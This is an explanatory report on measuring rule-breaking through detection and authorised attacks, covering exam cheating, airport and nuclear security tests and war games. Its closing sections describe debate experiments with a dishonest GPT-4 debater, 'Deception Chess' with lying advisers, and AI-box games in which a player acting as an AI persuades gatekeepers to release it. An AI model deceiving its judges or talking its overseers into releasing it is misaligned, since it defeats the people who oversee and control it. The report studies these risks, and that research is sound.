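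Volunteers do most of the checking, and their best evidence often comes from knowing a game's smallest details. Creatures in Super Mario 64 blink on an exact schedule, so a cut in the video can show up as a mistimed blink. Checking each run takes a lot of work, even with the checklist, because people still have to apply it by hand. Yoo and Kim include only cases with strong grounds, such as a confession or an official verdict, so even the 15-year delay comes from a fake that somebody eventually caught. Their list can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many fakes are still on the leaderboards.

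## What do exam cheating studies show about rules that depend on detection?

Exam authorities have much the same problem as speedrunning moderators, because a candidate who cheats successfully looks honest in the records. In November 2026, Rwanda cancelled the results of 1,630 of the 108,722 candidates who had sat its national A-level exams, or about 1.5%, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). If nobody was wrongly accused, that figure is the product of two others:

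share caught = share who cheated × detection rate

The records count only the cheating that supervisors detected. If supervisors caught every cheat, 1.5% of candidates cheated, but if they caught one in ten, 15% did. A rise in cancelled results could mean more cheating or better supervision, and an exam with no supervision would record no cheating.

Schools may punish only a small fraction of cheating. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or other staff cheated in about 200 classrooms a year in Chicago's public schools. In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), they wrote that they knew of only one instance in the previous decade when the school system had disciplined anyone for it. If the estimate holds for the whole decade, the system punished about one case in 2,000.

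Researchers can ask people whether they cheat, but the results depend on honest answers. They have also told people to cheat, searched exam answers for traces of cheating, and compared scores with and without supervision.

### Telling students to cheat

When researchers choose who will cheat in an exam, they know how many cheats there are to catch. Organisations send undercover testers past their own guards for the same reason. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, used chosen cheats to test Proctorio, a program that supervises exams taken at home. The program records candidates through their webcams and microphones, monitors how they use their computers, and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

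Thirty computer science students took a mock exam for a course they had already taken. The researchers told six of them to cheat in any way they could devise and five to act nervously, to see whether nerves alone would look suspicious. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. Six staff members who didn't know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings, with one reviewer per recording.

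| | Cheats identified, out of 6 | Honest students suspected, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0 |
| Human reviewers | 1 | 1 |

The software flagged no honest students, but this is little evidence that it can tell them from cheaters, because it flagged nobody.

The human check wasn't fully independent of the software. Reviewers watched a whole recording only if its suspicion score was above 30, and only spot-checked it if the score was 20 or below. One of the cheats scored 13. The reviewers also found full recordings so boring that they all ended up clicking through the moments the software had highlighted.

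Six cheats are too few to give a precise detection rate. If the software catches a share d of such cheats, and each case is independent, the chance that it misses all six is (1 − d)^6. That chance falls to 5% when

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

At one-sided 95% confidence, the software's true detection rate could be as high as about 39%. The reviewers caught one cheat in six, so their true rate could be as high as 58%. To show at the same confidence level that the software catches fewer than 5% of cheats, the researchers would have needed it to miss 59 in a row.

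Even the 39% limit assumes six independent trials. The six students knew who the other cheats were, could discuss their plans and mostly settled on similar approaches. If they amounted to only three independent trials, the limit would rise to 63%. Bergmans and colleagues conclude that the software's detection rate is "very close to zero", but six students are too few to establish that.

Their next test is better evidence for their conclusion. They knew who had cheated and looked for software settings that would rank each cheater among the most suspicious fifth of candidates, the group that another Dutch university recommends always reviewing by hand. No combination of settings worked for three of the six cheaters. Stricter thresholds wouldn't have helped with these three, because the software's measurements didn't distinguish them from honest students.

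The volunteers were probably harder to catch than ordinary candidates. They knew a lot about computers, and they had less reason to look anxious because the university paid them and their marks didn't count. But candidates with no special skill might also have escaped detection. The researchers had asked for technical cheating methods partly because an earlier, informal test suggested that the software could hardly detect traditional ones.

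### Traces in the answers

Cheating can also leave traces in the answers, and researchers can check for them years later. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for Chicago teachers who had altered their pupils' answer sheets or given them the answers. They had each third to seventh grader's answer to every question in the yearly reading and maths tests from 1993 to 2000.

They first looked for classes whose results jumped one year and stalled the next. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculated

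SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks in the middle both years scores 0.5. An excellent teacher's class might rank 0.95 this year and 0.5 the next, which gives about 1.15. If the teacher faked the gain, the pupils haven't learned the extra material and will probably do badly the following year. Their class might rank 0.95 and then 0.05, which gives about 1.8.

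The other signal was strange answer patterns. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures, including how unlikely it was that a group of pupils would give the same run of answers by chance, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Either signal can occur in an honest class. In most of the data, classes with somewhat odd answers were hardly more likely than others to have a large jump and stall in scores. But among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with a jump and stall rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which let them estimate how many classes had cheated without judging each one. Their estimate was 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cut-offs.

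They had a chance to check the method in spring 2002, when the head of Chicago's schools invited them to choose about 120 classes to be retested a few weeks after the normal exam. This time, specially trained staff gave the test and guarded the answer sheets. The table shows average gains in reading since the previous year.

| Type of class | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
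| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gain, but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes suspected of cheating lost more than half of their gain, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

The method still misses a lot of cheating. Jacob and Levitt altered some real answer sheets and checked how often their method detected the changes. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, it detected 4% of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected just under 60%, but only 34% if they made the changes less conspicuously. A teacher who changes fewer answers, or hides the changes better, is therefore much less likely to be counted, so they describe their estimate of 4–5% as a minimum.

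Students who copy from one another leave a different trace, which is shared mistakes. Two good students will often give the same correct answers, but they have less reason to pick the same wrong ones. Levitt and Lin (2015), in *Catching Cheating Students*, studied a science course with 242 students at a leading American university, where two students had reported seeing others cheat. They used each student's other results to estimate the chance that he or she would choose each option on a question. If b, c and d are the wrong options, and students i and j work independently, the chance that they make the same mistake on that question is

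p(i,b) × p(j,b) + p(i,c) × p(j,c) + p(i,d) × p(j,d)

where p(i,b) is the chance that student i chooses b. Adding this up over all the questions gives the number of shared mistakes to expect, which Levitt and Lin compared with the actual number.

In the suspect exam, pairs of students sitting side by side shared an average of 1.1 more wrong answers than other pairs, which averaged 2.3. These pairs were also 62 times as likely as a random pair to be among the 0.1% of pairs with the most unexpected matches. About 9% of neighbouring pairs, involving 18 students, were in the top 0.5%, though less than one pair would be expected there by chance. Levitt and Lin concluded that at least 10% of the class had cheated. This figure doesn't include anyone who used hidden notes or copied only a little.

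Friends who sit together may also study together and pick up the same misconceptions. To test this, the researchers recorded where students chose to sit for the final exam, then moved them to random seats before it began. Students who had chosen to sit together no longer shared an unusual number of mistakes, so studying together doesn't explain the earlier pattern.

Copying almost vanished in the final. But the professor had also raised the number of supervisors from one to four and used two versions of the exam with the questions in different orders, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. Levitt told The Harvard Crimson (2015) that he hoped people would see "how easy it is to prevent cheating on exams if you try". It was easy here partly because the professor controlled the room. Random seats and two versions of the exam also make copying harder without relying on detection.

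Catching the students was easier than punishing them. The professor reported 12, and four confessed, but the dean's office dropped the case after pressure from parents.

### Scores with and without supervision

If unsupervised candidates cheat, supervision should lower their scores. *Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) compared exam results in two online courses before and after the university began recording candidates by webcam. The courses and exams otherwise stayed the same. Average scores fell by 10–20%, according to Bergmans and colleagues' summary, and the drop persisted after Dendir and Maxwell adjusted for other differences. Students' characteristics also predicted their scores better under supervision, as expected if cheating had previously let weaker students score like stronger ones.

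This seems to conflict with the Twente result, since software that catches almost nobody shouldn't change much. The two studies used different products, and Dendir and Maxwell's students were probably less skilled with computers. But the results are compatible even if both products were equally poor at detection, because a candidate decides whether to cheat before knowing whether the software works. Someone who weighs only the consequences will cheat if

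benefit of cheating > believed chance of being caught × cost of being caught

Deterrence here depends only on how likely candidates think they are to be caught. Most of the Twente students thought the software would prevent cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which works because people believe in it. Such a deterrent lasts only until candidates learn the real detection rate, and it is weakest against those who test the system themselves or enjoy the challenge of beating it.

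Anxiety may also explain why supervised students score lower. In one experiment that Bergmans and colleagues describe, unsupervised students scored only 3% higher than those watched by webcam, and the researchers attributed the difference to anxiety. Anxiety is a less convincing explanation of the wider evidence. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites an analysis of 49 studies with more than 100,000 test takers, in which unsupervised scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The advantage was concentrated in tasks whose answers are easy to look up, and there is no obvious reason why anxiety would affect those tasks most.

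The same paper also cites contrary evidence from about 2,000 students whose assessments moved online. Their unsupervised exam scores had a correlation of 0.59 with their supervised ones, which the researchers took to mean that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. But a correlation can't rule out widespread cheating, because it would be the same if every student had gained ten marks by cheating.

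The difference in average scores between supervised and unsupervised exams doesn't show how many people cheated. An average gain of 10 marks could mean that everybody gained 10, or that a quarter of the class gained 40 and the rest gained nothing. The difference also includes only the cheating that supervision stops, so it misses candidates who cheat equally well with and without supervision, who are the best at evading detection.

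### Changing motive without changing ability

Chicago's schools provide some evidence that teachers cheat more when they have more reason to. From 1996, the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to make low-scoring pupils in some grades repeat the year. Jacob and Levitt estimated that these policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points respectively in classes well below average, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Cheating didn't increase in average or better classes, where the policies posed little threat. The increase presumably didn't come from teachers getting better at altering answer sheets.

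In *The effects of privacy-non-invasive interventions on cheating prevention and user experience*, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2023) varied motive in an experiment with 997 people in Britain. Participants had ten minutes to answer five maths and reasoning questions online. They were paid £2 and promised another £15 if they got everything right. All had agreed not to look for help on the internet. The researchers had posted the questions on websites that generated a different wrong answer for each visitor, so a participant who entered one of those answers had almost certainly looked it up.

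The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of three messages during the test, or none.

| Message | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Reminder of the honour code | 11.9% |
| Warning of punishment | 13.1% |
| Notice of monitoring | 15.5% |

The reminder cut cheating by nearly half, although participants could still look up answers as easily as before, so at least that much of the cheating depended on motive rather than ability. The reminder had the largest effect, but the differences between the three messages were small enough to be due to chance. The effect of the monitoring notice could also have been due to chance, so this experiment gives only weak evidence that people cheat less when they believe they will be detected.

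The stakes were low, and the true cheating rates may have been higher, since the websites couldn't be used to identify anyone who got help elsewhere. About one in eight people cheated despite the reminder. An appeal to honour only works on people who care at least a little about honour, and a designer can't assume that every loophole seeker does.

### Detecting answers written by AI

AI tools let candidates with little knowledge do much more than they could before. A chatbot's answer needn't contain a neighbour's mistakes, so institutions have turned to software that tries to recognise AI-written text. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* cites a 2023 test of 14 such detectors. They missed about a fifth of AI-written passages, and about half after someone had edited or machine-paraphrased the text.

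Detection errors can fall mainly on honest people. Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested commercial detectors on summaries of published research. The detectors flagged 38–80% of summaries that AI had lightly edited, a use many institutions allow, but fewer than 4% of AI rewrites that another program had disguised. At those rates, if 30 students used AI for permitted edits and ten handed in disguised AI text, a detector would on average flag at least 11 of the 30 who followed the rules and fewer than one of the ten who broke them.

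These were research summaries rather than exam answers, so the rates could differ in an exam. But the same problem affects estimates of how common AI use is. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) acknowledges that its results may describe only detectable AI use. As with Rwanda's cancelled results, the number of flagged essays depends on the detector as well as on the writers.

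### ACCA moves its exams back to centres

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, introduced remote exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since March 2026, it has held its scheduled exams in centres, except in countries that have none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* attributes the decision to concerns about security "as technology evolves". Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were advancing faster than safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. The Accountant quotes her as saying that ACCA had worked "intensively" against misconduct but that cheats were "probably working at a quicker pace".

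ACCA's explanation doesn't include a cheating rate, so the decision shows how one designer judged the contest but not how often candidates cheated. Two other British accountancy bodies still allow some online exams, although one said in 2024 that reports of cheating were still rising.

ACCA moved exams to exam centres instead of relying on better detection of cheating at home. Staff in a centre can control the room and the equipment, which leaves fewer ways to cheat and fewer things to watch for. The designer therefore doesn't need to be as good with technology as the most skilled candidate. Randomly assigned seats in the science exam took the same approach on a much smaller scale.

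Returning to in-person exams also makes them less convenient. ACCA says that the vast majority of its students already used centres, but PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes one who faced a 280-mile round trip, and others complained that Devon and Cornwall had no centre. In universities, some object that exam halls may test the wrong skills. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) quotes a provost who called a return to them "the worst thing we could do".

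Exam halls still need detection. *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (Tes, November 2026) reported that England's exam regulator had told exam boards to train invigilators to deal with wearable devices before the following summer. ACCA also has to police its own exception, and cancels the result of anyone who takes a remote exam in a different country from the one they gave when booking.

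## What do authorised attacks on checkpoints and guarded sites show?

Security agencies test their own guards by planting offenders, much as the Twente researchers did to test exam software. They send people through airport checkpoints with fake bombs, or have a mock assault team attack a nuclear power station. But somebody has to write rules for the authorised attackers, and real attackers don't have to follow those rules.

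The exercise's organiser decides what the attackers may carry, where and when they may attack, who gets a warning and what counts as success. The organiser often works for the same institution as the guards. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the routine at American airports, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags. Officials write a scenario that specifies the forbidden item and how the tester will carry it. They tell the airport's security director and the local police, but not the screeners, that testing is about to begin. Testers then pose as passengers. Afterwards they go over the results with the screeners, and any screener who failed must retrain before doing that task again.

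In *How Not to Red Team*, the security analyst Micah Zenko argues that authorised attacks should be independent, unannounced and similar to what a motivated attacker would do, and that the institution must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. Few of the exercises below met all of these conditions.

### Sixty-seven successes in 70 attempts

In 2015, auditors tried 70 times to get weapons and fake explosives past airport checkpoints, and succeeded 67 times. They worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which TSA belongs to. The result became public only because somebody leaked it to ABC News. According to TIME, an alarm sounded in one test, but the officer who then searched the auditor by hand missed the fake explosive.

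Zenko reports that the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the auditors did not have "any specialized background or training". Their tests are therefore some evidence of what an ordinary smuggler could do, even though TIME called them "Red Teams", which suggests elite attackers. Roth also said that his office's audits had repeatedly found human error, "often a simple failure to follow protocol".

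On the Elo scale, 67 wins and three losses correspond to a lead of about 540 points. Between two chess players, that would mean a very large difference in skill, but here there may have been no capability gap. The auditors also broke a clear rule against carrying weapons, and the enforcement failed, so they didn't need to find a loophole.

The task favours even a smuggler without much talent. TSA screens about 2 million passengers a day and hardly any of them has a bomb, so a screener has good reason to expect the next bag to be harmless. The auditors worked for the department that oversees the checkpoints, so they may also have had better information than most smugglers, and that advantage does not require much talent either.

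Weak enforcement can be hard to fix, however. Roth told Congress that tests of some systems showed no improvement after 115 audits in 11 years and billions of dollars spent on technology. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, cites the same office's 2014 finding that TSA was no better at screening checked baggage than in 2009, despite spending $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training. Bumgardner blames complacent staff, but also limited technology and procedures that are "often vague or open to interpretation".

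The auditors tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked its source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source also called this an improvement on 2015. TSA had opened a training academy in the meantime, which may have helped, but the two rounds also differed in scope. The inspector general's 2015 report dealt with body scanners and the officers who use them, while the 2017 tests covered checkpoint equipment more broadly. The department classified the detailed results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from better screening.

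### How TSA tests itself

TSA also runs its own covert tests through two offices. Inspection looks for weaknesses anywhere in the screening system, and Security Operations checks whether screeners follow the procedures.

GAO found that Inspection chose its tests using intelligence reports and TSA's formal assessments of the most likely threats, while Security Operations relied mainly on its managers' judgement. TSA's 2016 assessment included 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for travellers it considers low-risk, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for the 2017 fiscal year involved those lanes. An airport could therefore do well on its tests without being tested against the most likely attacks.

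The quality of the data was a bigger problem. For years, airport staff had organised many of the tests of their own colleagues. When TSA hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, the screeners did worse. TSA concluded that the earlier results had probably overstated screeners' performance, partly because local staff found it hard to keep the tests secret. One small airport struggled to find testers its screeners wouldn't recognise, so it used new employees, National Guard members and FBI staff.

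TSA then set up travelling teams to repeat some of the airports' tests, on the assumption that both groups should get similar detection rates. GAO analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and another 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The two groups' results agreed closely enough for checked baggage, but not at the checkpoints. That pattern would make sense if checkpoint screeners were still recognising testers, because the people who screen checked bags don't normally see the passenger. If so, running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of how well screeners do when they recognise the tester.

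Inspection was more careful about secrecy. It told the airport's security director only just before testing began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round. Its managers said they couldn't reliably stop the news from spreading once screeners at one checkpoint knew about the testing.

TSA was slow to resolve the weaknesses that tests found. In 2015, it created a process for dealing with weaknesses that affected the whole system. Inspection submitted nine, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them, though it may have reduced some of the risks without completing the paperwork. In some cases, TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should be responsible. GAO attributed the delays partly to a lack of deadlines, and TSA agreed to set them. The inspector general also made eight recommendations after the 2017 tests, and according to Bumgardner,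 TSA had closed one of them by June 2019.

TSA has to change equipment, procedures and habits at about 440 airports, whereas Nintendo could send every player the same correction. Even so, the break rate can stay high for years after the designer learns exactly what is wrong, and a more capable designer wouldn't necessarily act any faster.

### Guards who know an attack is coming

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at each commercial nuclear power plant every three years with a "force-on-force" exercise, in which a mock assault team attacks the site. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how these exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first visited the plant, learned the number and positions of its guards, and rehearsed attacks on a model of the site. They then planned the exercise to probe possible weak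 points, with advice from serving members of the military's Special Operations Command. The assault team tried to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment that a real attack would have damaged the reactor core or its spent fuel.

The NRC held 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a site that processes nuclear fuel.

| Result | Meaning | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards successfully carried out the site's approved plan | 30 |
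| Marginal | The attackers reached some of the equipment they needed to destroy, but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the plan effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual distorted the result too much to judge | 0 |

The attackers succeeded in 6% of the exercises, or 9% if the marginal exercise counts as a success. Earlier years were similar: the defence has been ineffective in zero to two exercises a year since 2018.

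The trade magazine POWER noted that nuclear guards had failed only one of 23 exercises in 2014, a far better record than the airport screeners'. The attackers' skill can't explain the difference, because the less skilled attackers succeeded more often. Auditors with no special training succeeded in 96% of their attempts at airports, while attacks planned with special operations expertise succeeded in 6% of exercises at nuclear sites.

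One likely reason is that the nuclear guards knew they would be attacked. The site must provide a second security force for the exercise while its normal force keeps protecting the plant, and the inspectors' visit makes the purpose obvious. A guard waiting for a mock assault is much more alert than a screener on an ordinary shift. The exercises therefore show what the guards can do when they are ready, but provide much less evidence of how they would respond to a surprise attack.

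The NRC also limits the attackers to the equipment, tactics and other characteristics in its "design-basis threat", the official description of the attack a site must be able to defeat. A site that passes has shown that it can stop that attack, but the exercises don't test it against a team that is larger, better equipped or more inventive than the description allows. Safety restricts the exercises further. The attackers simulate their weapons and explosives, and the NRC called off two exercises in 2025 because of bad weather, which wouldn't necessarily deter real attackers.

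If the guards stop the attackers with a method that the site's plan didn't anticipate, the NRC may classify the exercise as indeterminate. This makes sense for a regulator that wants to test the plan, but it means the results don't fully measure what the guards can do.

After 2028, the NRC intends to stop running these exercises and instead observe a single exercise that each site conducts itself. The site would then be partly responsible for both the attack and the defence. At the airports, tests that local staff ran on their own colleagues made screening look better than it was. Having NRC inspectors watch should help, but a lower failure rate after the change would be weak evidence that the sites had become more secure.

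### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military held a $250 million war game, Millennium Challenge, to test new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. More than 13,500 people took part, some in live manoeuvres and others in a computer simulation set in 2007. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) reports that the American team, Blue, had 350 people and the opposing team, Red, had 90. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded Red. General Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the event, promised beforehand that Red would have "the ability to win here".

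Red struck first and sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. Real troops were waiting to carry out a landing that depended on the fleet, so Kernan had the ships refloated.

In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper objected that the exercise's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship, because Blue needed the rest to continue. By his account, the controllers then restricted Red much more tightly. They refused its requests to use chemical weapons, and from 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death. When Blue lacked the strength to capture four islands, they told Red to surrender two.

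Van Riper gave up command after six days. Blue later achieved most of its aims, but he argues in his report that results after 29 July could not show how Blue would do against an enemy that thinks and adapts. Some earlier conditions had also favoured Blue. For example, it had weapons that did not yet exist and fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned in 2007.

Kernan defended the exercise in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Van Riper had judged it as a contest, but its main purpose was to test whether commanders could plan and communicate in new ways. The transport aircraft for the live landing were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue could have waited for chemical weapons to disperse or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had no time for either.

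He also argued that errors in the simulation had helped Red. The live ships had to stay in designated training areas near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match, which put the fleet much closer to Red than the Navy would normally have allowed. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance but conceded that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from Red's point of view.

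Van Riper was right about the scripting. In a passage quoted by Zenko, U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says that the controllers restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", though the report also calls the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". The Defense Science Board (2003), which advises the Pentagon, complained that the command's presentation of the results did not separate what had happened from interpretation and opinion.

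The opening attack is harder to judge. Van Riper's report corrects for one fault in the simulation, which had prevented Blue from shooting down certain missiles, and finds that it accounted for only one lost ship. But the report doesn't correct for the fleet's position. The organisers could have rerun the attack with the ships at a normal distance and all their defences on, which would have shown how much Red's success owed to the errors. Kernan said that the advantage of simulations is that people can stop them, change something and try again.

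Red's attack succeeded even though Red had fewer people and weaker equipment than Blue, so a general capability advantage does not explain the result. According to Zenko, the command's final report says that Red surprised Blue largely because Blue kept to well-known American tactics. Van Riper, who had spent a career in the American military, was unusually well placed to predict them.

### Biases in opposite directions

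Authorised attackers in red-team exercises often know more about the defences than a real attacker would, as Van Riper did about his opponent, and this raises the break rate. The advantage is large in the nuclear exercises, because the inspectors who plan the attack have already seen the guards' positions. A real attacker might learn the same things by bribing an employee or having worked at the site, so the break rate is too high only to the extent that the exercise provides information a real attacker couldn't get.

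Authorised attackers also have no reason to fear punishment, whereas real smugglers may go to prison, which may make them more nervous and easier to spot. More importantly, many people who could get a weapon through a checkpoint never try because, like exam candidates, they respond to the risk they think they are taking. The 67 successes therefore suggest that the checkpoints would have done little to stop someone who didn't mind being caught, but not that 96% of potential attackers would get through.

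Rules that forbid the most effective attacks lower the break rate. Some of these rules are unavoidable, since nobody can use live explosives at a nuclear plant. Others, like the order to surrender two islands, protect the schedule or the defender's chances. The rules may exclude the attack that would be most useful to know about, and an organiser can't avoid this without already knowing which attacks matter.

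There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Suppose real attackers would succeed 30% of the time, inside knowledge raises the success rate to 50%, and the exercise's rules then cut it to 10%. The organiser sees only the 10% and may conclude the site is fairly safe. If the rules had cut the rate to 45%, the same site would have looked less safe than it was.

Organisers can measure some of these effects by changing one condition at a time. TSA did this when it had a contractor repeat the airports' own tests, and the difference in detection rates gave a rough idea of how much the local tests overstated the screeners' performance. The same approach could compare attackers who have seen a site's plans with attackers who haven't. It is less useful for moves too dangerous to allow in any version of the exercise.

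The public also sees an unrepresentative sample of results. The NRC publishes its totals every year, but the 2015 airport figure came from a leak, and dramatic failures are probably more likely to leak than successes. The Pentagon kept Van Riper's report secret for 22 years. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that campaigns for access to government records, officials took 11 years to answer a request for the report and then released only part of it.

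## How can an experiment create a capability gap on purpose?

When the TSA changed who ran its airport tests, it learned how much the tests had overstated the screeners' performance. A researcher could also vary skill by changing who takes part, but hackers, speedrunners and mock assault teams arrive with whatever skill they have, and organisers rarely measure it. Some experimenters have therefore tried to create a gap themselves. Most gave one side something the other lacked. This is easier than finding people of very different ability, but it doesn't always produce the same kind of gap.

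### Debaters who have read the story

The easiest advantage for an experimenter to give one side is information. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a version of the experiment that *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had proposed four years earlier, with people playing the AI debaters. They recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team.

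Each debate was about a hard question on a science fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations, which added up to 3.5% of the story in an average debate. The judge decided when to end the debate and gave a probability for each answer. The dishonest debater is the loophole seeker, and the judge enforces a rule that only the right answer should win.

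For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancies", in which the judge talked to a single expert who argued for the right answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

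A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once and answered 50–50 would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they questioned one expert who might be lying. In consultancies, they would have scored better on average by stopping at once and answering 50–50.

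The gap in this experiment was access to the text of a story, and the judge could have closed it with an hour of reading. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a larger gap in knowledge, or a gap in reasoning or persuasion, might have different effects. They also can't rule out that a dishonest strategy their debaters never thought of would have beaten the judges. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to make good use of important evidence.

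The researchers did vary skill in one way, by having the AI model GPT-4 take the experts' place. Judges were then right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Judges seemed to do better in debates and worse in consultancies with skilled humans than with GPT-4. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant.

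Those AI results are now dated. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, has since listed skill at persuasion among the risks "once deemed theoretical" that have appeared in real systems. In later AI-only debates run by Engels and colleagues, greater ability helped the judge more than the debaters.

### Advisers who play better chess

In 2023, a few volunteers used chess to create a real difference in skill. A weak player faced an opponent who would normally win, and took advice from three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted the weak player to lose. The weak player knew some advisers were lying but not which ones. The volunteers meant this to model people who need AI systems' help to make AI safe but can't tell which systems to trust.

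Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first game. The weak player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. This gap of about 700 points was too small for the design, which needs an opponent who reliably beats the player and loses to the advisers. By the Elo formula, an opponent rated exactly halfway between them would beat the player only about 88% of the time and lose to the advisers equally often. Raising both figures to 95% requires a gap of more than 1,000 points between the player and the advisers.

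Alex beat a chess program that Zane estimated was rated 1200 to 1300. Alone, Alex would have had about a 9% chance of winning, so the advice, including the lies, probably helped on balance. But Alex was also 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had planned to build trust with good moves and betray Alex later, but the program's position collapsed first. The same adviser also made up a warning that Alex's queen might get trapped, which turned out to be correct and saved Alex from a serious mistake.

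The second game had a wider gap, with a player new to chess and advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The player lost. Short of time, he captured a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion while the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying, but hadn't understood that there were two liars. The advisers also found it hard to explain anything beyond the next move or two to him, so they argued from general principles, and a false argument of that kind can sound as good as a true one.

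The organiser ran only these two games. One win and one loss can't show whether a wider gap favours the liars, and neither player played comparison games without advice or with three honest advisers. Still, the design deserves more use, because chess ratings measure the gap before the game starts and a strong program can check afterwards how good each piece of advice was.

### Playing the part of an AI

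Another approach is to have one person pretend to be far more capable than the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, did this in the "AI-box" games, which he began playing in the early 2000s. One player acts as an AI confined to a computer, and the other acts as a gatekeeper who can release it. They talk by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper can keep saying no.

Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) reports that the gatekeepers in his first two games, who stood to receive $10 and $20 for holding out, both released him. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and stopped.

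Others have repeated the game. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI, one of them lasting five hours, and later won another. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes releasing the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours.

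| Player in the AI's role | Games | Times released | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, first two games | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Thousands of dollars |
| Tuxedage | 5 | 2 | In two of the losses, $300 to play and $750 for a win |
| Ra, against Datawitch | 1 | 1 | None |

The largest series is missing from the table. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself and won "many - but not all" of them.

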